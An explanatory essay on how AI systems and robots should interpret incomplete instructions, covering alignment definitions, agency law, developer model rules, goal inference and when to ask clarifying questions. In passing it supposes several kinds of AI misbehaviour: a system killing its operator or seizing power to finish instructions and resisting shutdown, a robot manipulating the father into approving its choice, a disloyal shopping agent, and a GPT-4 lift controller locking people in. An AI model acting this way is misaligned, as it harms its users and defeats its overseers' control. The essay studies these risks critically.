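Gabriel worries that an AI given instructions will follow them too literally. The next few targets correct this, but a father who is clear and well informed can still want something that harms other people, so Gabriel settles on values as the target. Since people disagree about morality, he looks for principles they could endorse through a fair process rather than trying to find the one true moral theory. Each successive target protects against more of the father's mistakes, but it also gives the robot more to decide and more chances to be wrong.

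Others, such as Roko in *Alignment as Aimability or as Goalcraft?*, divide the field in two. Roko uses "aimability" for making AI systems do what their owner or user intends, good or bad, and "goalcraft" for choosing goals that lead to the best outcomes. His Twitter polls found people split fairly evenly over which of these "alignment" means. The division fits the first and last items on Gabriel's list but not those in between. A robot that keeps the bleach off the loose shelf because the father would object is arguably either aiming better at his goal or making a small choice of goal for him.

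### Whatever the operator wants

Paul Christiano's *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018) concerns aimability. It defines an AI as aligned with an operator if the AI is trying to do what the operator wants it to do. The forum discussion *What precisely do we mean by AI alignment?* links this definition to the "motivation-competence split", Rohin Shah's term for separating what a system is trying to do from how well it does it.

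Christiano intends the definition *de dicto*. In his example, an AI believes that its operator likes apples and goes to buy some, but the operator prefers oranges. Christiano still calls the AI aligned because it is trying to get whatever the operator wants, even though it has a false belief about what that is. On the *de re* reading, the AI wouldn't count as aligned, because it isn't trying to get oranges.

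The clause affects how the robot responds to correction. Suppose the robot has concluded that the father means the shelf at 200 cm, and he says "No, this one" or "Stop." If its goal is to have the bleach at 200 cm, his remark is an obstacle. If its goal is whatever he wants, the remark gives it information about that goal and a reason to change course.

But "wants" could refer to any of the last three rows of the kitchen table. Christiano concedes that "what the operator wants" is unclear, and he counts clarifying it as part of the alignment problem. One participant in the forum discussion doubts that people can decide what they mean, or put it into words, well enough to align even another person reliably. That doubt is too pessimistic for the soup meat request, but it is more plausible for requests whose consequences the speaker hasn't imagined.

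### "Do what I mean"

Programmers tried a modest version of this in the 1960s. Warren Teitelman's DWIM, short for "Do What I Mean", guessed what a user of the Lisp programming language had meant to type and corrected the error. The Jargon File, a dictionary of programmers' slang, tells of a user at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto who typed "delete *$" to remove his backup files, whose names ended in a dollar sign. There were none, so DWIM interpreted the command as "delete *", which means every file on the disk, and started deleting. He stopped it after about half a dozen files. The correction was reasonable as a guess about typing, but DWIM had no information about why anyone deletes files.

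On the website Arbital, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky ranked more ambitious versions by how much of the user the system models. At the bottom, the system doesn't know that people who ask it to cure a patient's cancer want the patient to live, so they have to veto every plan that would kill him. Further up, the system knows roughly what people care about. Above that, it has a psychological model of the user and can infer the reason for the request. At the next level, it can notice when another fact would change the user's mind. At the top, it does what people would ask for if they knew far more and reasoned far better, which Yudkowsky calls coherent extrapolated volition.

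Yudkowsky cautions that a system at the level just below the top should warn the user rather than act on a prediction that he would change his mind, unless people have good reason to trust that prediction. In the kitchen example, the robot would tell the father about the brackets before choosing another shelf for him.

Seth Herd proposes making this the central goal of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities or better. In *Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI*, he calls the target "do what I mean and check". The system learns what people tend to mean by what they say, and its only motive is to carry that out. It does not try to learn what they want in some deeper sense. Herd compares it to a good employee. When her boss asks for a report, she repeats back which report she will prepare and when. When he tells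 her to raise sales of one product, she doesn't do it by taking sales from another. Even if she is sure he secretly wants a holiday, she doesn't clear his calendar without asking.

Herd's first main argument is that nobody has to solve ethics before switching the system on, because people can work out what they want as they go. His second is that a system that roughly follows instructions can help its makers find and repair its faults, because "stop" and "tell me the truth about your goals" are also instructions. Both arguments depend on there being months or years between near-human and superhuman ability, and Herd accepts that a fast jump could rule the scheme out. He also asserts that current language models understand what people mean more than 90% of the time, and thinks careful questioning could make this adequate. He cites no measurement for the figure, and the rate would surely depend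 on the request.

Following instructions is also an unsafe goal to pursue without limit. In Herd's examples, a very capable system might kill its operator after the first instruction so that nothing could interrupt the work, or seize power to be sure of carrying out every later command. Giving weight to future commands prevents the killing, but it also gives the system a reason to avoid being switched off. Whether a system that understands an instruction will also comply with it is a separate question, discussed later with the argument about incomplete goals.

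### Mistaken fathers, pliable fathers and notes on the fridge

Suppose the father tells the robot to pour the last of the bleach into an empty juice bottle. The robot checks, and he confirms that he meant exactly what he said. A robot that only follows instructions then has no reason left to refuse. A robot that aims at his informed preferences or at moral values would still have one. But it might also overrule fathers who are right, and people have good reason to want to decide what happens in their own kitchens. This case for deference is weaker when someone else bears the risk, such as the toddler, who had no part in the conversation.

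Manipulation is harder to guard against. If the designer scores the robot by whether the father says afterwards that it did what he meant, the robot can improve its score by understanding him better or by making him easier to satisfy. It could put the bottle at 150 cm and tell him this is surely the shelf he meant. If he is tired, he may agree, and may even come to remember it that way. Herd describes the risk that a system will steer its principal towards outcomes the system prefers, even when it has been ordered not to pursue them directly.

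Christiano's *de dicto* clause doesn't remove this risk by itself, since "whatever he wants" also covers whatever the robot gets him to want. The designer could define the target as what the speaker wanted when he gave the instruction. The robot would then gain nothing by persuading him afterwards, but it would also have no reason to listen if he changed his mind for a good reason. No choice of moment seems to solve both problems. Some influence is harmless anyway, such as a question that helps an undecided father settle on the cabinet.

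It may also be unclear whose meaning counts. The mother may say that the bleach belongs under the sink, while the bottle's label says "store on the highest shelf" and there is a note on the fridge from last week. Software agents come across such texts all the time in web pages and emails. OpenAI ranks the sources of instructions in the order platform, developer, user and tool, according to *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, a commentary on an early version of the company's written rules for its models. By default, the model must treat quoted text, attachments and tool output as information, not as orders. By this rule, the robot should treat the label as evidence of what the father might want, but shouldn't obey it as if he had said it. The ranking doesn't settle a disagreement between the parents, because both are users.

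### How agency law reads an instruction

Courts have long dealt with people who act for others on incomplete instructions. In law, an *agent* is a person who agrees to act on behalf of another person, the *principal*, and under the principal's control. The standard summary of the American rules is the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, published by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and professors. Section 2.02, reprinted in Open Casebook's *Agency*, authorizes an agent to do what the principal has designated or implied and whatever is "necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives", as the agent reasonably understands them.

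Section 2.02 also defines a reasonable reading of the principal's words. If the agent knows what the principal means, that meaning governs. If not, the test is how a reasonable person in the agent's position would read the words in context, given what the agent has notice of and its duty to the principal. So when the father says "the top shelf" while looking at the one at 170 cm, and the listener knows which shelf he means, the listener should use that shelf, because the speaker's reference takes priority over the semantic reference.

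The agent's understanding of the objectives must also be reasonable. Open Casebook gives the example of a driver who has to take a package across the country. He may buy petrol on the principal's behalf, but not a games console. In a harder example, a photographer lets her manager endorse and deposit cheques, and the manager understands that she may not make other agreements. One cheque has a line on the back stating that endorsing it gives up all claims against the magazine that sent it. Under section 2.02, the manager seems to have no authority to give up the claims, even though she was literally told to endorse cheques.

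Sometimes the job does include accepting such terms. American Law Institute's *11th Circuit Court of Appeals Cites Restatement 3rd of Agency* (2018) reports a ruling that homeowners were bound by terms printed on packages of shingles their roofers had opened, because buying and installing the shingles included accepting the terms of sale. A software agent that clicks "I agree" while buying something raises much the same question about whether its user is bound.

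Under section 3.09 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), an agent's authority ends when circumstances should lead the agent to conclude that the principal would no longer consent. A human helper who finds the shelf's brackets loose therefore has no authority to put the bleach there, whatever the father said. Section 3.09 doesn't authorize the helper to use another shelf instead. To decide whether that is allowed, the helper has to return to section 2.02 and ask what the father's objectives reasonably imply.

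The law doesn't go as far as Gabriel's "interests". In *Defining agency and its scope* (2015), DeMott, the *Restatement*'s reporter, distinguishes an agent, who extends the principal, from a substitute, who has to act in someone's best interests. She says that an agent should read instructions as the principal would wish at the time the agent decides how to act. Contract law uses an earlier date. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) calls the law "aligned" in a contract case to the extent that it serves the parties as they would have wished when they made the contract. Under the contract standard, a robot would follow the wishes the father had when he spoke, while under the agency standard it would follow his new wishes if he changed his mind. The same choice of date made manipulation hard to rule out, and agency law relies on a duty of loyalty to stop agents from abusing it.

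Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, compare section 2.02 with value alignment in AI because both deal with incomplete instructions. In one of their examples, a principal wants a document delivered overnight, by 10 a.m., for at most $100. UPS charges $95 and the Postal Service $75. Choosing UPS would probably be reasonable if the mail has been unreliable lately. An agent who spent $150 would have to pay the extra $50. They also mention a real shopping bot that bought a dozen eggs for $31.43. An order for eggs seems to imply "at a sensible price", but what is sensible changes after an outbreak of bird flu.

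The comparison has limits that Riedl and Desai partly acknowledge. Unlike software, human agents agree to the relationship and can lose money or go to prison if they abuse it. A company that supplies a shopping agent may also have its own interests. If the company has a deal with a more expensive seller, the agent might buy an item for $450 after finding the same item for $425. The user would get an item within budget and never learn of the disloyalty.

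Acting reasonably is also different from doing what the principal wanted. Open Textbooks for Hong Kong explains that an agent who reasonably interprets an ambiguous instruction doesn't owe damages if the principal later rejects what was done. This rule protects the agent from blame for a reasonable mistake, but it doesn't prevent the harm the mistake can cause. An agent who reasonably misreads an instruction about where to store bleach may still leave it where a toddler can drink it.

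### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

AI developers now write their own rules for interpreting instructions. In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) tells its models to obey users and developers within a chain of command, except where an instruction falls into a category that requires refusal or a safer kind of answer. The models should consider the intent and context behind an instruction as well as its wording, but they shouldn't pursue goals on their own that the instructions neither state nor imply. For instance, a model can advise a user about trouble with a colleague, but it must not message the colleague itself. OpenAI explains in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that benefiting humanity is the company's own goal, which it does not want models to pursue autonomously.

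Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, asks Claude to read a request "neither too literally nor too liberally". Someone who asks for a word that means "happy" may want several to choose from, so giving only one may be too literal. Someone who asks for help with the flow of an essay probably doesn't want its content changed, so rewriting the argument would be too liberal. Claude should also consider the goal behind the request, standards the user hasn't stated, and the user's wellbeing and right to make their own decisions. If it notices other bugs while fixing the one the user asked about, it should point them out but not necessarily fix them. It should ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous.

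Both companies let a model use an instruction's purpose to interpret it, but are wary of a model that acts on its own theory of what the user really wants. Anthropic gives more weight to the user's deeper goals and wellbeing. In the loose shelf example, both sets of rules would probably lead the robot to mention the brackets and hold off, without starting to repair the cabinet.

### Borrowing the judges' rules

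Rules need interpreting too. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4 to run a lift under Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, the first of which forbids a robot from letting a human come to harm. When a couple who hadn't heard about an epidemic outside asked to go to the lobby, the model locked them in for their own safety. It let them out once the researchers added that some time had passed.

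To see how common such disagreements are, He and colleagues adapted 56 rules from an earlier constitution for Claude and had five open models judge whether the replies in 1,000 real chatbot conversations complied with each rule. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For a rule about desiring only humanity's benefit, the figure was over 85%. All five models tended to read the rules broadly, though for a few rules most of them chose narrow readings. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so the exact rates may not hold for newer ones.

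He and colleagues then told the models how to read the rules, using 12 strategies adapted from those that judges apply to statutes. One tells the model to keep to the text, another to follow the purpose. They measured disagreement by entropy:

H = −∑ p(y) log p(y)

p(y) is the share of judges who reach verdict y. With two possible verdicts and logarithms to base 2, H is 0 if all five judges agree, 0.72 if one dissents and 0.97 if they split three to two. On the five most disputed rules, tested on 5,000 conversations, disagreement was highest, or close to it, when the judges had no guidance. Most strategies helped with a rule against making unsupported assumptions about the user, but only a few helped with the rule about humanity's benefit.

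Narrowing the set of permitted strategies can sometimes increase disagreement, though the paper also argues that narrowing can only reduce it. If 11 of the 12 strategies lead to "complies" and one to "violates", the entropy is 0.41. If the judges may use only two strategies, one leading to each verdict, the entropy rises to 1. Giving all the judges the same single strategy avoids the problem if they apply it in the same way.

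He and colleagues also had a model rewrite disputed rules until simulated readers with different strategies agreed more often, much as a government agency turns a vague statute into detailed regulations. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) goes further and proposes that AI assistants follow the law of agency itself by keeping within a defined scope, avoiding conflicts of interest and asking the user when necessary. It also suggests that institutions could require AI systems to justify how they interpreted safety-relevant instructions. Justifications would add something that consistency can't provide, since readers who agree may still have missed what the rule's author meant. For example, five robots told to interpret "the top shelf" by its text alone might all carry the bleach to the bookcase.

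## Inferring the goal and deciding whether to ask

The robot can treat the father's words as evidence about what he wants, rather than applying one fixed rule for interpreting "the top shelf." It can consider several possible goals and act once one is likely enough. If none is, it can ask him.

### The instruction as evidence

Bayes' rule gives the probability of a goal after the robot hears some words:

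P(goal | words) = P(words | goal) · P(goal) / Σ P(words | g) · P(g)

The sum runs over every goal g that the robot is considering. Suppose there are two, and before the father speaks, the robot assigns probability 0.7 to "keep it from the child" and 0.3 to "store it with the cleaning products". If the father had the first goal, he would say "top shelf" with probability 0.6, because a high shelf is an obvious safe place. If he had the second goal, he would say it with probability 0.2, because he keeps the cleaning products in several places.

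| Goal | Prior | Probability of saying "top shelf" | Prior × probability | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep it from the child | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.42 | 0.875 |
| Store it with the cleaning products | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.06 | 0.125 |

The two products add up to 0.48, and dividing each by 0.48 gives the posteriors. The words are three times as likely under the first goal, so the odds in its favour rise from 7:3 to 7:1. The Rational Speech Acts model used the same rule to infer which shelf he meant. Here the rule is used to infer his reason for wanting the bottle moved, which the robot needs if it can't reach that shelf.

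The father's behaviour before he speaks can supply the prior. In Wan, Mao and Tenenbaum's *HandMeThat* (2022), a text-only test with 10,000 episodes, a robot watches someone take fruit out of the fridge and put it on the countertop. She then asks for "that one on the table". A rag, a cooked burger and a knife are on the table, and she probably wants the knife so she can slice the fruit. The programs that learned the task by trial and error succeeded in fewer than 20% of episodes, though these were 2022 systems.

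The likelihoods are harder to get, because no table lists what fathers say when they have a given goal. In *Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog*, Ma, Qu and colleagues (2025) get them from a language model. They prompt it to play a person with a given goal and measure the probability it assigns to the user's actual words. Their method also addresses a weakness of the table above. Bayes' rule divides all the probability among the listed goals, so if the father only wants the counter clear for cooking, the robot will assign 87.5% probability to a goal he doesn't have. Ma and colleagues add an entry called "Unspecified", for which the model plays a person with no stated goal. If a user says "I'd like something refreshing" and the list contains only cocoa and noodles, "Unspecified" fits the words best, and the program proposes new goals. In their experiments a language model also played the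 user, which probably makes the method look better than it is, because a language model may predict real fathers' words less well.

### A game in which only the human knows the score

*Inverse reinforcement learning* infers what people want from their behaviour. The algorithm looks for a *reward function*, a score for each outcome or action, under which that behaviour would be the best choice or close to it. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) identifies two flaws in using this method to give a robot its goals. The first is that a robot that watches someone in the morning and learns that coffee is rewarding could end up wanting coffee itself. The second is that a person making coffee as efficiently as possible is a poor teacher, because she won't stop to show the robot where the spare coffee is.

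Their alternative is a game for two players, a human and a robot. It has a set of world states, a set of actions for each player, probabilities for how the actions change the state, a starting distribution, and a discount on later rewards. The reward depends on a parameter θ, which represents what the human wants. The human knows θ and the robot has only a prior over it, but both receive the same reward. The human therefore has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to learn, even though nobody programs teaching or learning as a goal.

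An example with office supplies shows how teaching arises. The human moves first and can make two staples, two paperclips, or one of each. The robot then makes 90 staples, 90 paperclips, or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ. Suppose θ is 0.49, so the human slightly prefers staples. If she were working alone, she would make two staples, worth 1.02. But if she does that with the robot watching, it concludes that she prefers staples and makes 90, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, she loses 0.02 on her own turn, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. Her best policy is to make one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, whereas a person working alone would do so only when θ is exactly 1/2.

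Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also proved that at least one optimal pair of strategies depends only on the current state and the robot's belief about θ. The robot therefore doesn't need to store the conversation once it has updated that belief. Finding such a pair still takes a lot of computation. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) reduced this computation by an exponential factor and dropped the assumption that the human is rational.

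The best pair of strategies depends on the players coordinating in advance, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues admit is infeasible in practice. A robot that treats everything the father does as a lesson will learn things he never meant to teach. If he puts one bottle high and one low because his hands were full, the robot may conclude that he prefers to keep them apart.

### What the choice of words adds

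In this framework, speaking is one more action. Lin, Fried and colleagues (2022), in *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context*, studied what a request reveals beyond the thing it asks for. If a customer picks an expensive JetBlue flight, a program that sees only the choice might guess that she likes expensive flights. But she called it "the JetBlue flight", which suggests that the airline mattered to her and the price perhaps didn't. Their model assumes that speakers mix two aims:

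P(words | θ) = α · P_action(words | θ) + (1 − α) · P_reward(words | θ)

P_action is high for words that get the listener to choose the right flight now, and P_reward is high for words that describe what the speaker likes in general. α sets the balance between the two, and Lin and colleagues used 0.5.

They tested the model on a game in which one person had made-up flight preferences and another had to book flights for her. The booker could guess or ask for another description. Both players lost points for a wrong guess and earned more for a right one if the booker hadn't asked. After reading the conversations, the full model picked the best of three unseen flights 59.1% of the time. A version that used only the chosen flights got 52.8%, and one that used only the descriptions got 57.8%, so most of the gain came from the descriptions. The test used only the 91 games in which the pairs had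 communicated best. Some descriptions remain ambiguous. "The cheap JetBlue flight" may express a liking for JetBlue or just identify a flight, just as "the top shelf" in the bleach example may express a wish to have the bleach high up or just identify a shelf.

Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *How to talk so AI will learn*, asked when a speaker should give an *instruction*, which names an action, and when a *description*, which says what is good or bad. Their example is mushroom picking, where a guide can say "take the spotted red one" or "blue ones are bad". The answer depends on H, the number of choices the listener will make before the speaker can say anything more:

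Value of the words = (1/H) · benefit now + (1 − 1/H) · average benefit in later situations

If H is 1, the speaker is directly supervising the listener, and only the first term counts. In simulations with 84 different patches of three mushrooms, instructions did best at H = 1, reaching the highest possible average score. Descriptions did better when the listener had to continue alone. In a behavioural experiment, the model predicted which kind of language people used.

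Their simplest listener picks an action at random when an instruction names one that isn't available. Similarly, "Put it on the top shelf" doesn't help a robot that can't reach the top shelf, though the robot could still use "keep it where the little one can't get at it" to choose a place, even in another house. Sumers and colleagues address this problem with a listener that infers which preferences would have made the instruction a good one to give. *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback* (2020) had earlier found that a model with some of this pragmatic reasoning came close to human performance at learning from feedback in ordinary language.

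### Wants and mistakes look alike

All these methods assume something about how people's goals lead to their actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that this assumption can't be learned by watching people act.

They split a person into a reward function R and a *planner* p, which turns the reward function into behaviour and includes all the person's biases and lapses. The observer sees only the behaviour, p(R). If the father leaves the bleach on the counter most evenings, he may want it out of the toddler's reach and keep forgetting. He may find the counter handy and not worry about the toddler. Or, absurdly, he may want the toddler to get at it but be so bad at pursuing his aims that he does the opposite of what would achieve them. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would turn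 that reward function into that behaviour. Watching for longer doesn't help, because the theorem holds even for an observer who knows exactly what the person would do in every situation.

Scientists usually deal with this kind of problem by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given pair of planner and reward function, and they argue that the simplest pairs are useless. In one, the person wants nothing and simply behaves as he does. In another, he wants to do exactly what he is doing at each moment. Describing either pair takes little more than describing the behaviour, whereas a sensible account has to describe his wishes and his failings separately. Reversing both the planner and the reward function also gives a pair about as simple as the original. This argument is less rigorous than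 the first theorem, because program length depends on the programming language and they have to assume a "reasonable" one.

The father can say what he wants, but this doesn't solve the problem, because speaking is behaviour too, and a planner that makes him say the opposite of what he wants also fits his words. The robot has to assume that people mostly mean what they say. The 0.6 and 0.2 in the worked example reflect that assumption, and the robot could not have learned them from listening alone.

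The theorem is less of a problem for the bleach example than it sounds. Armstrong and Mindermann note that people often agree about when someone is being irrational, so they must share the kind of assumptions the robot needs, and its builders can put those in. Nobody will build a robot that concludes the father wanted to poison someone and failed. The theorem matters more for choosing between the first two accounts, forgetfulness and indifference, because both are ordinary and they call for different responses from the robot. Its choice then depends on the builders' assumptions, and more data can't correct those if they are wrong.

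Some newer systems take these assumptions from a language model. MIT AeroAstro's *LLMs help robots understand vague instructions and focus on key details* describes a method called Masked IRL, in which a person moves the robot's arm through a task and gives a vague instruction such as "stay close". One language model expands this to "stay close to the surface of the table", and another marks which details of the scene matter. With this method, the robot identified unstated preferences up to 15% more often than with comparable methods. The second model's marks are judgements about what a sensible person would care about, which the arm's movements alone don't contain.

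### What a question is worth

Asking the father is another way to get evidence, and it costs him some time and patience. M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, define the value of a question as the expected improvement in the outcome:

V(question) = E[best expected outcome after the answer] − best expected outcome now

E averages over the answers the user might give. The robot should ask if V is greater than the cost of asking.

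In the worked example, a robot that acts on "keep it from the child" without asking is wrong with probability 0.125. Suppose a wrong guess carries a loss of 10, a question carries a loss of 1, and the father's answer would resolve the ambiguity. Guessing has an expected loss of 0.125 × 10 = 1.25, which is more than 1, so the robot should ask. If a wrong guess carries a loss of only 4, the expected loss is 0.5, and the robot should act without asking. Guessing and asking have equal expected loss when a wrong guess carries a loss of 8.

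So a robot can be equally unsure in two situations and be right to ask in only one of them. Whatever the stakes, asking is also useless if every answer would lead to the same action.

Irreversible harm usually favours asking. If either wrong guess carried a loss of 1,000, the robot would have to be more than 99.9% sure before it could skip the question. In the kitchen, however, one mistake is much worse than the other. If the robot puts the bleach up high and the father wanted it with the detergent, he has to move it, a loss of perhaps 2. If the robot puts it in a low cupboard with the detergent and he wanted it away from the toddler, the loss may be 1,000. The expected loss is therefore 0.125 × 2 = 0.25 for the high shelf and 0.875 × 1,000 = 875 for the low cupboard. A question could save at most 0.25, so the robot should put the bottle up high without asking. It needs to ask when no safe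 choice is available, for example if he says "pour out the old one" and there are two bottles that look the same.

If a mistake can be undone, the robot can also act first and check afterwards, by putting the bottle somewhere and then saying "Like that?" Suppose the check counts as a loss of 0.2, because he only has to glance up, and moving the bottle again counts as a loss of 2. With a 0.125 chance of a mistake, the expected loss is 0.2 + 0.125 × 2 = 0.45, which is less than the loss from asking first, even if an uncorrected mistake would be a loss of 10. If the damage happens at once, the check comes too late. The expected loss is then 0.2 + 0.125 × 10 = 1.45, and asking first is better again.

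An impatient father may not answer, which makes asking less useful. If he answers with probability r and the robot has to guess when he doesn't, the value of the question falls from 1.25 to 1.25r. If the disutility of asking is 1, asking is worthwhile only if he answers more than 80% of the time. When the possible harm is serious, though, the robot shouldn't guess if he doesn't answer, and can keep hold of the bottle until he does.

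M R and colleagues model a user whose patience runs out over several questions. The chance that the user stops after answering at most b questions, out of a maximum of B, is

Pr(p ≤ b) = (b/B)^α

With α set to 1.5 and a maximum of ten questions, the user has a 3% chance of stopping after the first answer and a 35% chance of having stopped by the fifth. A robot with such a user should ask its most valuable question first, since it may not get to ask the others.

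### From SHRDLU to trained questions

Programs have queried unclear instructions since the early days of AI. When a user typed "Grasp the pyramid" and the scene contained more than one, Terry Winograd's SHRDLU replied that it didn't understand which pyramid the user meant. In the same demonstration, the user told it to find a block taller than the one it was holding and put "it" into the box. SHRDLU stated what it assumed "it" referred to and proceeded. Both replies would also be good ones from a household robot. But SHRDLU had no way to estimate how much harm a mistake would do, which hardly mattered in a simulated world of toy blocks.

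By 1999, Eric Horvitz was recommending that interfaces account for uncertainty about the user's goals and weigh the downsides of asking. For a long time, designers still had to write the rules for when a program should ask, and more recently they put those rules in a prompt. Two studies from 2026 instead train a language model to ask better questions.

M R and colleagues published a paper in October in which they took detailed descriptions of photographs, hid up to 15 details from each, and had a language model rewrite the rest as a casual request. They then trained Qwen3-8B, a fairly small open model, to question a simulated user who knew the full description, rewarding it for the share of hidden details it included in its final description. With one question allowed per hidden detail, the untrained model recovered 27.7% of the details and the trained model 78.2%. Without questions, both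 recovered about 14%, so the training had improved the model's questions, not its guesses.

They then ran a preregistered study with 76 people and 456 sessions. Each participant looked at a photograph, wrote a request for an image like it, and answered the assistant's questions until they chose to stop. On average, people answered 2.81 questions with the trained model and 4.90 with the untrained one, and finished in 440 seconds instead of 534. The trained model's images were also slightly closer to the photographs on the similarity scale the researchers used. Its questions were about 21 words longer and people wrote longer answers, so the total amount of text increased.

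This is good evidence that a model can learn *what* to ask, but much weaker evidence that it can learn *whether* to ask, because in the human study the assistant asked a question every turn until the person stopped it. When the trained models could decide for themselves when to stop in the simulations, they usually stopped too early, and recovery fell by 7 to 13 percentage points. Training with impatient simulated users didn't help with impatient users either. The participants also had the answer to every question in front of them, unlike a father who hasn't thought about the folding step in the hall.

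Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) looked at questions that the user can't answer. In April they presented CLARITI, a model with 8 billion parameters that asks questions about a software bug report before a separate agent tries to fix the bug. They removed information from real reports, and GPT-5, which had the full report, played the user. The results on 250 reports were:

| What the coding agent received | Bugs fixed | Questions asked on average |
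|---|---|---|
| The incomplete report only | 22.4% | none |
| The report and answers to GPT-5's questions | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| The report and answers to CLARITI's questions | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| The full report | 41.6% | none |

The results for CLARITI and GPT-5 differ by three bugs, so the two are about equally good, but CLARITI needed 41% fewer questions. Its training rewarded questions whose answers were in the full report but not in the incomplete one. It also gave extra weight to the kinds of information that had most affected success in an earlier test, where error messages had the largest effect. Asking for a stack trace, the program's record of where it crashed, is useful because a user can paste one in. A question about the order in which the program's internal parts run may be just as relevant, but the user is unlikely to know the answer.

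When Vijayvargiya and colleagues removed the reward for answerable questions, success fell to 24.4%, hardly better than not asking at all. Unanswerable questions may do harm by filling the agent's input with useless exchanges. Even in the full version, only about 37% of questions counted as answerable, roughly the same share as GPT-5's. For one bug report, where GPT-5 asked only unanswerable questions, CLARITI asked none.

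### Should an agent always ask?

People don't ask for clarification every time an instruction could mean two things, though a cautious designer might want a robot to. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (Madge, Purver and Poesio, 2025) examined 100 conversations in which one player told another how to build a structure from blocks in the game Minecraft. The conversations contained 182 clarification questions, but the builders almost never asked about an ambiguous reference. Only one ambiguous phrase was close to the subject of a later question. Builders did ask when an instruction left out something about the task, for instance "what color blocks?" Otherwise they usually built something and then checked, with "like that?" or "is this good?"

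Many of the ambiguous phrases did no harm. When the instructor says "that's perfect", it rarely matters whether "that" means the last block or the whole tower. But guessing sometimes caused trouble. One builder misread "the previous one" and had to redo the work, and another had to make extensive changes after guessing at "the same thing on the other side".

Madge and colleagues gave the same conversations to language models, which asked more about ambiguous references than the human builders had and less about the task. Of the 16 ambiguous references to objects in the scene, the human builders had asked about none, and Llama 3.3 70B asked a relevant question about five. The prompt required the models to include a question if an instruction was potentially unclear, so this is weak evidence of what they would do unprompted. The study also didn't measure whether the models' questions would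 have helped.

The builders' habits are roughly what one would predict from the value of a question. A misplaced block takes a few seconds to fix, the instructor is watching, and placing a block and then saying "like that?" takes less effort than asking in advance. Acting first and then checking would also suit the robot while the father is in the kitchen, but it would be reckless if he had just left for work and the toddler was awake. So the study gives no reason to copy people's rate of asking in settings where mistakes last longer.

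It does count against always asking. Almost every household order is ambiguous in the roboticists' sense, and a father asked which cloth, which hand and which side of the sink may stop listening before the robot gets to the shelf. In the photograph study, people answered a median of three questions per session. If the father also stops after three, and the robot has used them on details he doesn't care about, it will have to guess about the bleach.

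The best argument for asking more often than the formula recommends is that the robot estimates the formula's probabilities itself. Suppose a wrong guess means a loss of 10, and the robot puts its chance of being wrong at 1% when the true figure is 12.5%. It calculates an expected loss of 0.1 and acts without asking, but the real expected loss is 1.25. An overconfident robot will therefore skip the questions it most needs to ask. A fixed rule, such as "always ask before pouring anything away", doesn't depend on the robot's estimate of its own reliability. The rule will produce some pointless questions, but the father may put up with them if it covers only the few actions that nobody can undo.

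## Robots that must find the object an instruction names

The formula for deciding whether to ask needs a list of candidate shelves, each with a probability. A real robot has to make that list from camera images, so a shelf it doesn't detect gets no probability.

### From the sentence to the movement

*3D Instruction Ambiguity Detection* (Ding, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes AmbiVer, a system that uses a video of a room to judge whether an instruction is ambiguous. AmbiVer doesn't move anything, but a robot that acts has to do much of the same work first, and AmbiVer's settings show how "the top shelf" could be lost in that process.

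The system first parses the sentence into an action, a target, attributes and relations. The father's order names the bleach and the shelf. If the parser records only the bleach as the target, the robot will look for a bottle and never list the shelves. When Ding and colleagues gave their object detector the whole sentence instead of just the target, AmbiVer's accuracy fell from 66.2% to 62.1%.

The detector, Grounding DINO, takes words and an image and returns boxes around whatever might match, each with a confidence score. It searches only what the camera captures, so the camera's field of view in effect becomes the contextual domain. If the bookcase is behind the robot, the robot will choose the cabinet's shelf at 200 cm, which may be right, but only by luck. If the image cuts the cabinet off at 180 cm, the highest shelf in view is at 170 cm. The robot can reach that shelf, so it will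 put the bleach there and report success.

The same shelf appears in many of the roughly 100 video frames, so AmbiVer has to merge boxes that show the same object. It traces a line from the camera through each box and merges two boxes if their lines pass within 30 cm of each other at a suitable angle and the boxes are similar enough in size. Without merging, accuracy fell to 58.6%, because the system mistook several views of one object for several objects. But merging is a problem for the kitchen cabinet, whose shelves are 30 cm apart. Lines through the middles of neighbouring shelves will usually pass closer than that, so the system could merge the shelf at 200 cm with the one at 170 cm.

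Each merged object then gets a score:

S = Σ (confidence × box area) / Σ (box area)

AmbiVer gives larger boxes more weight and keeps the six objects with the highest scores. The kitchen has seven shelves, so AmbiVer must drop at least one. That could easily be the top shelf, which the robot sees from below and at a steep angle. The score measures how well an object matches "shelf" and doesn't factor in height.

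Finally, a vision-language model uses images of the remaining candidates and a top-down map of the room to choose between them. The map helps with references like "the chair by the window", but it can't distinguish between the shelves of a cabinet because they are directly above one another.

A robot that acts still has to choose a shelf, plan and move. Its plan has to include opening the cabinet door first and account for the arm being unable to reach 200 cm. Even with the right shelf and a sound plan, the robot may leave the bottle half over the edge.

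### Why a near tie doesn't stop the robot

Detectors like Grounding DINO turn the phrase and the regions of an image into vectors and give a region a high score if the two fit. The usual rule is then to take the region with the highest score:

chosen object = the x that maximises score(x, phrase)

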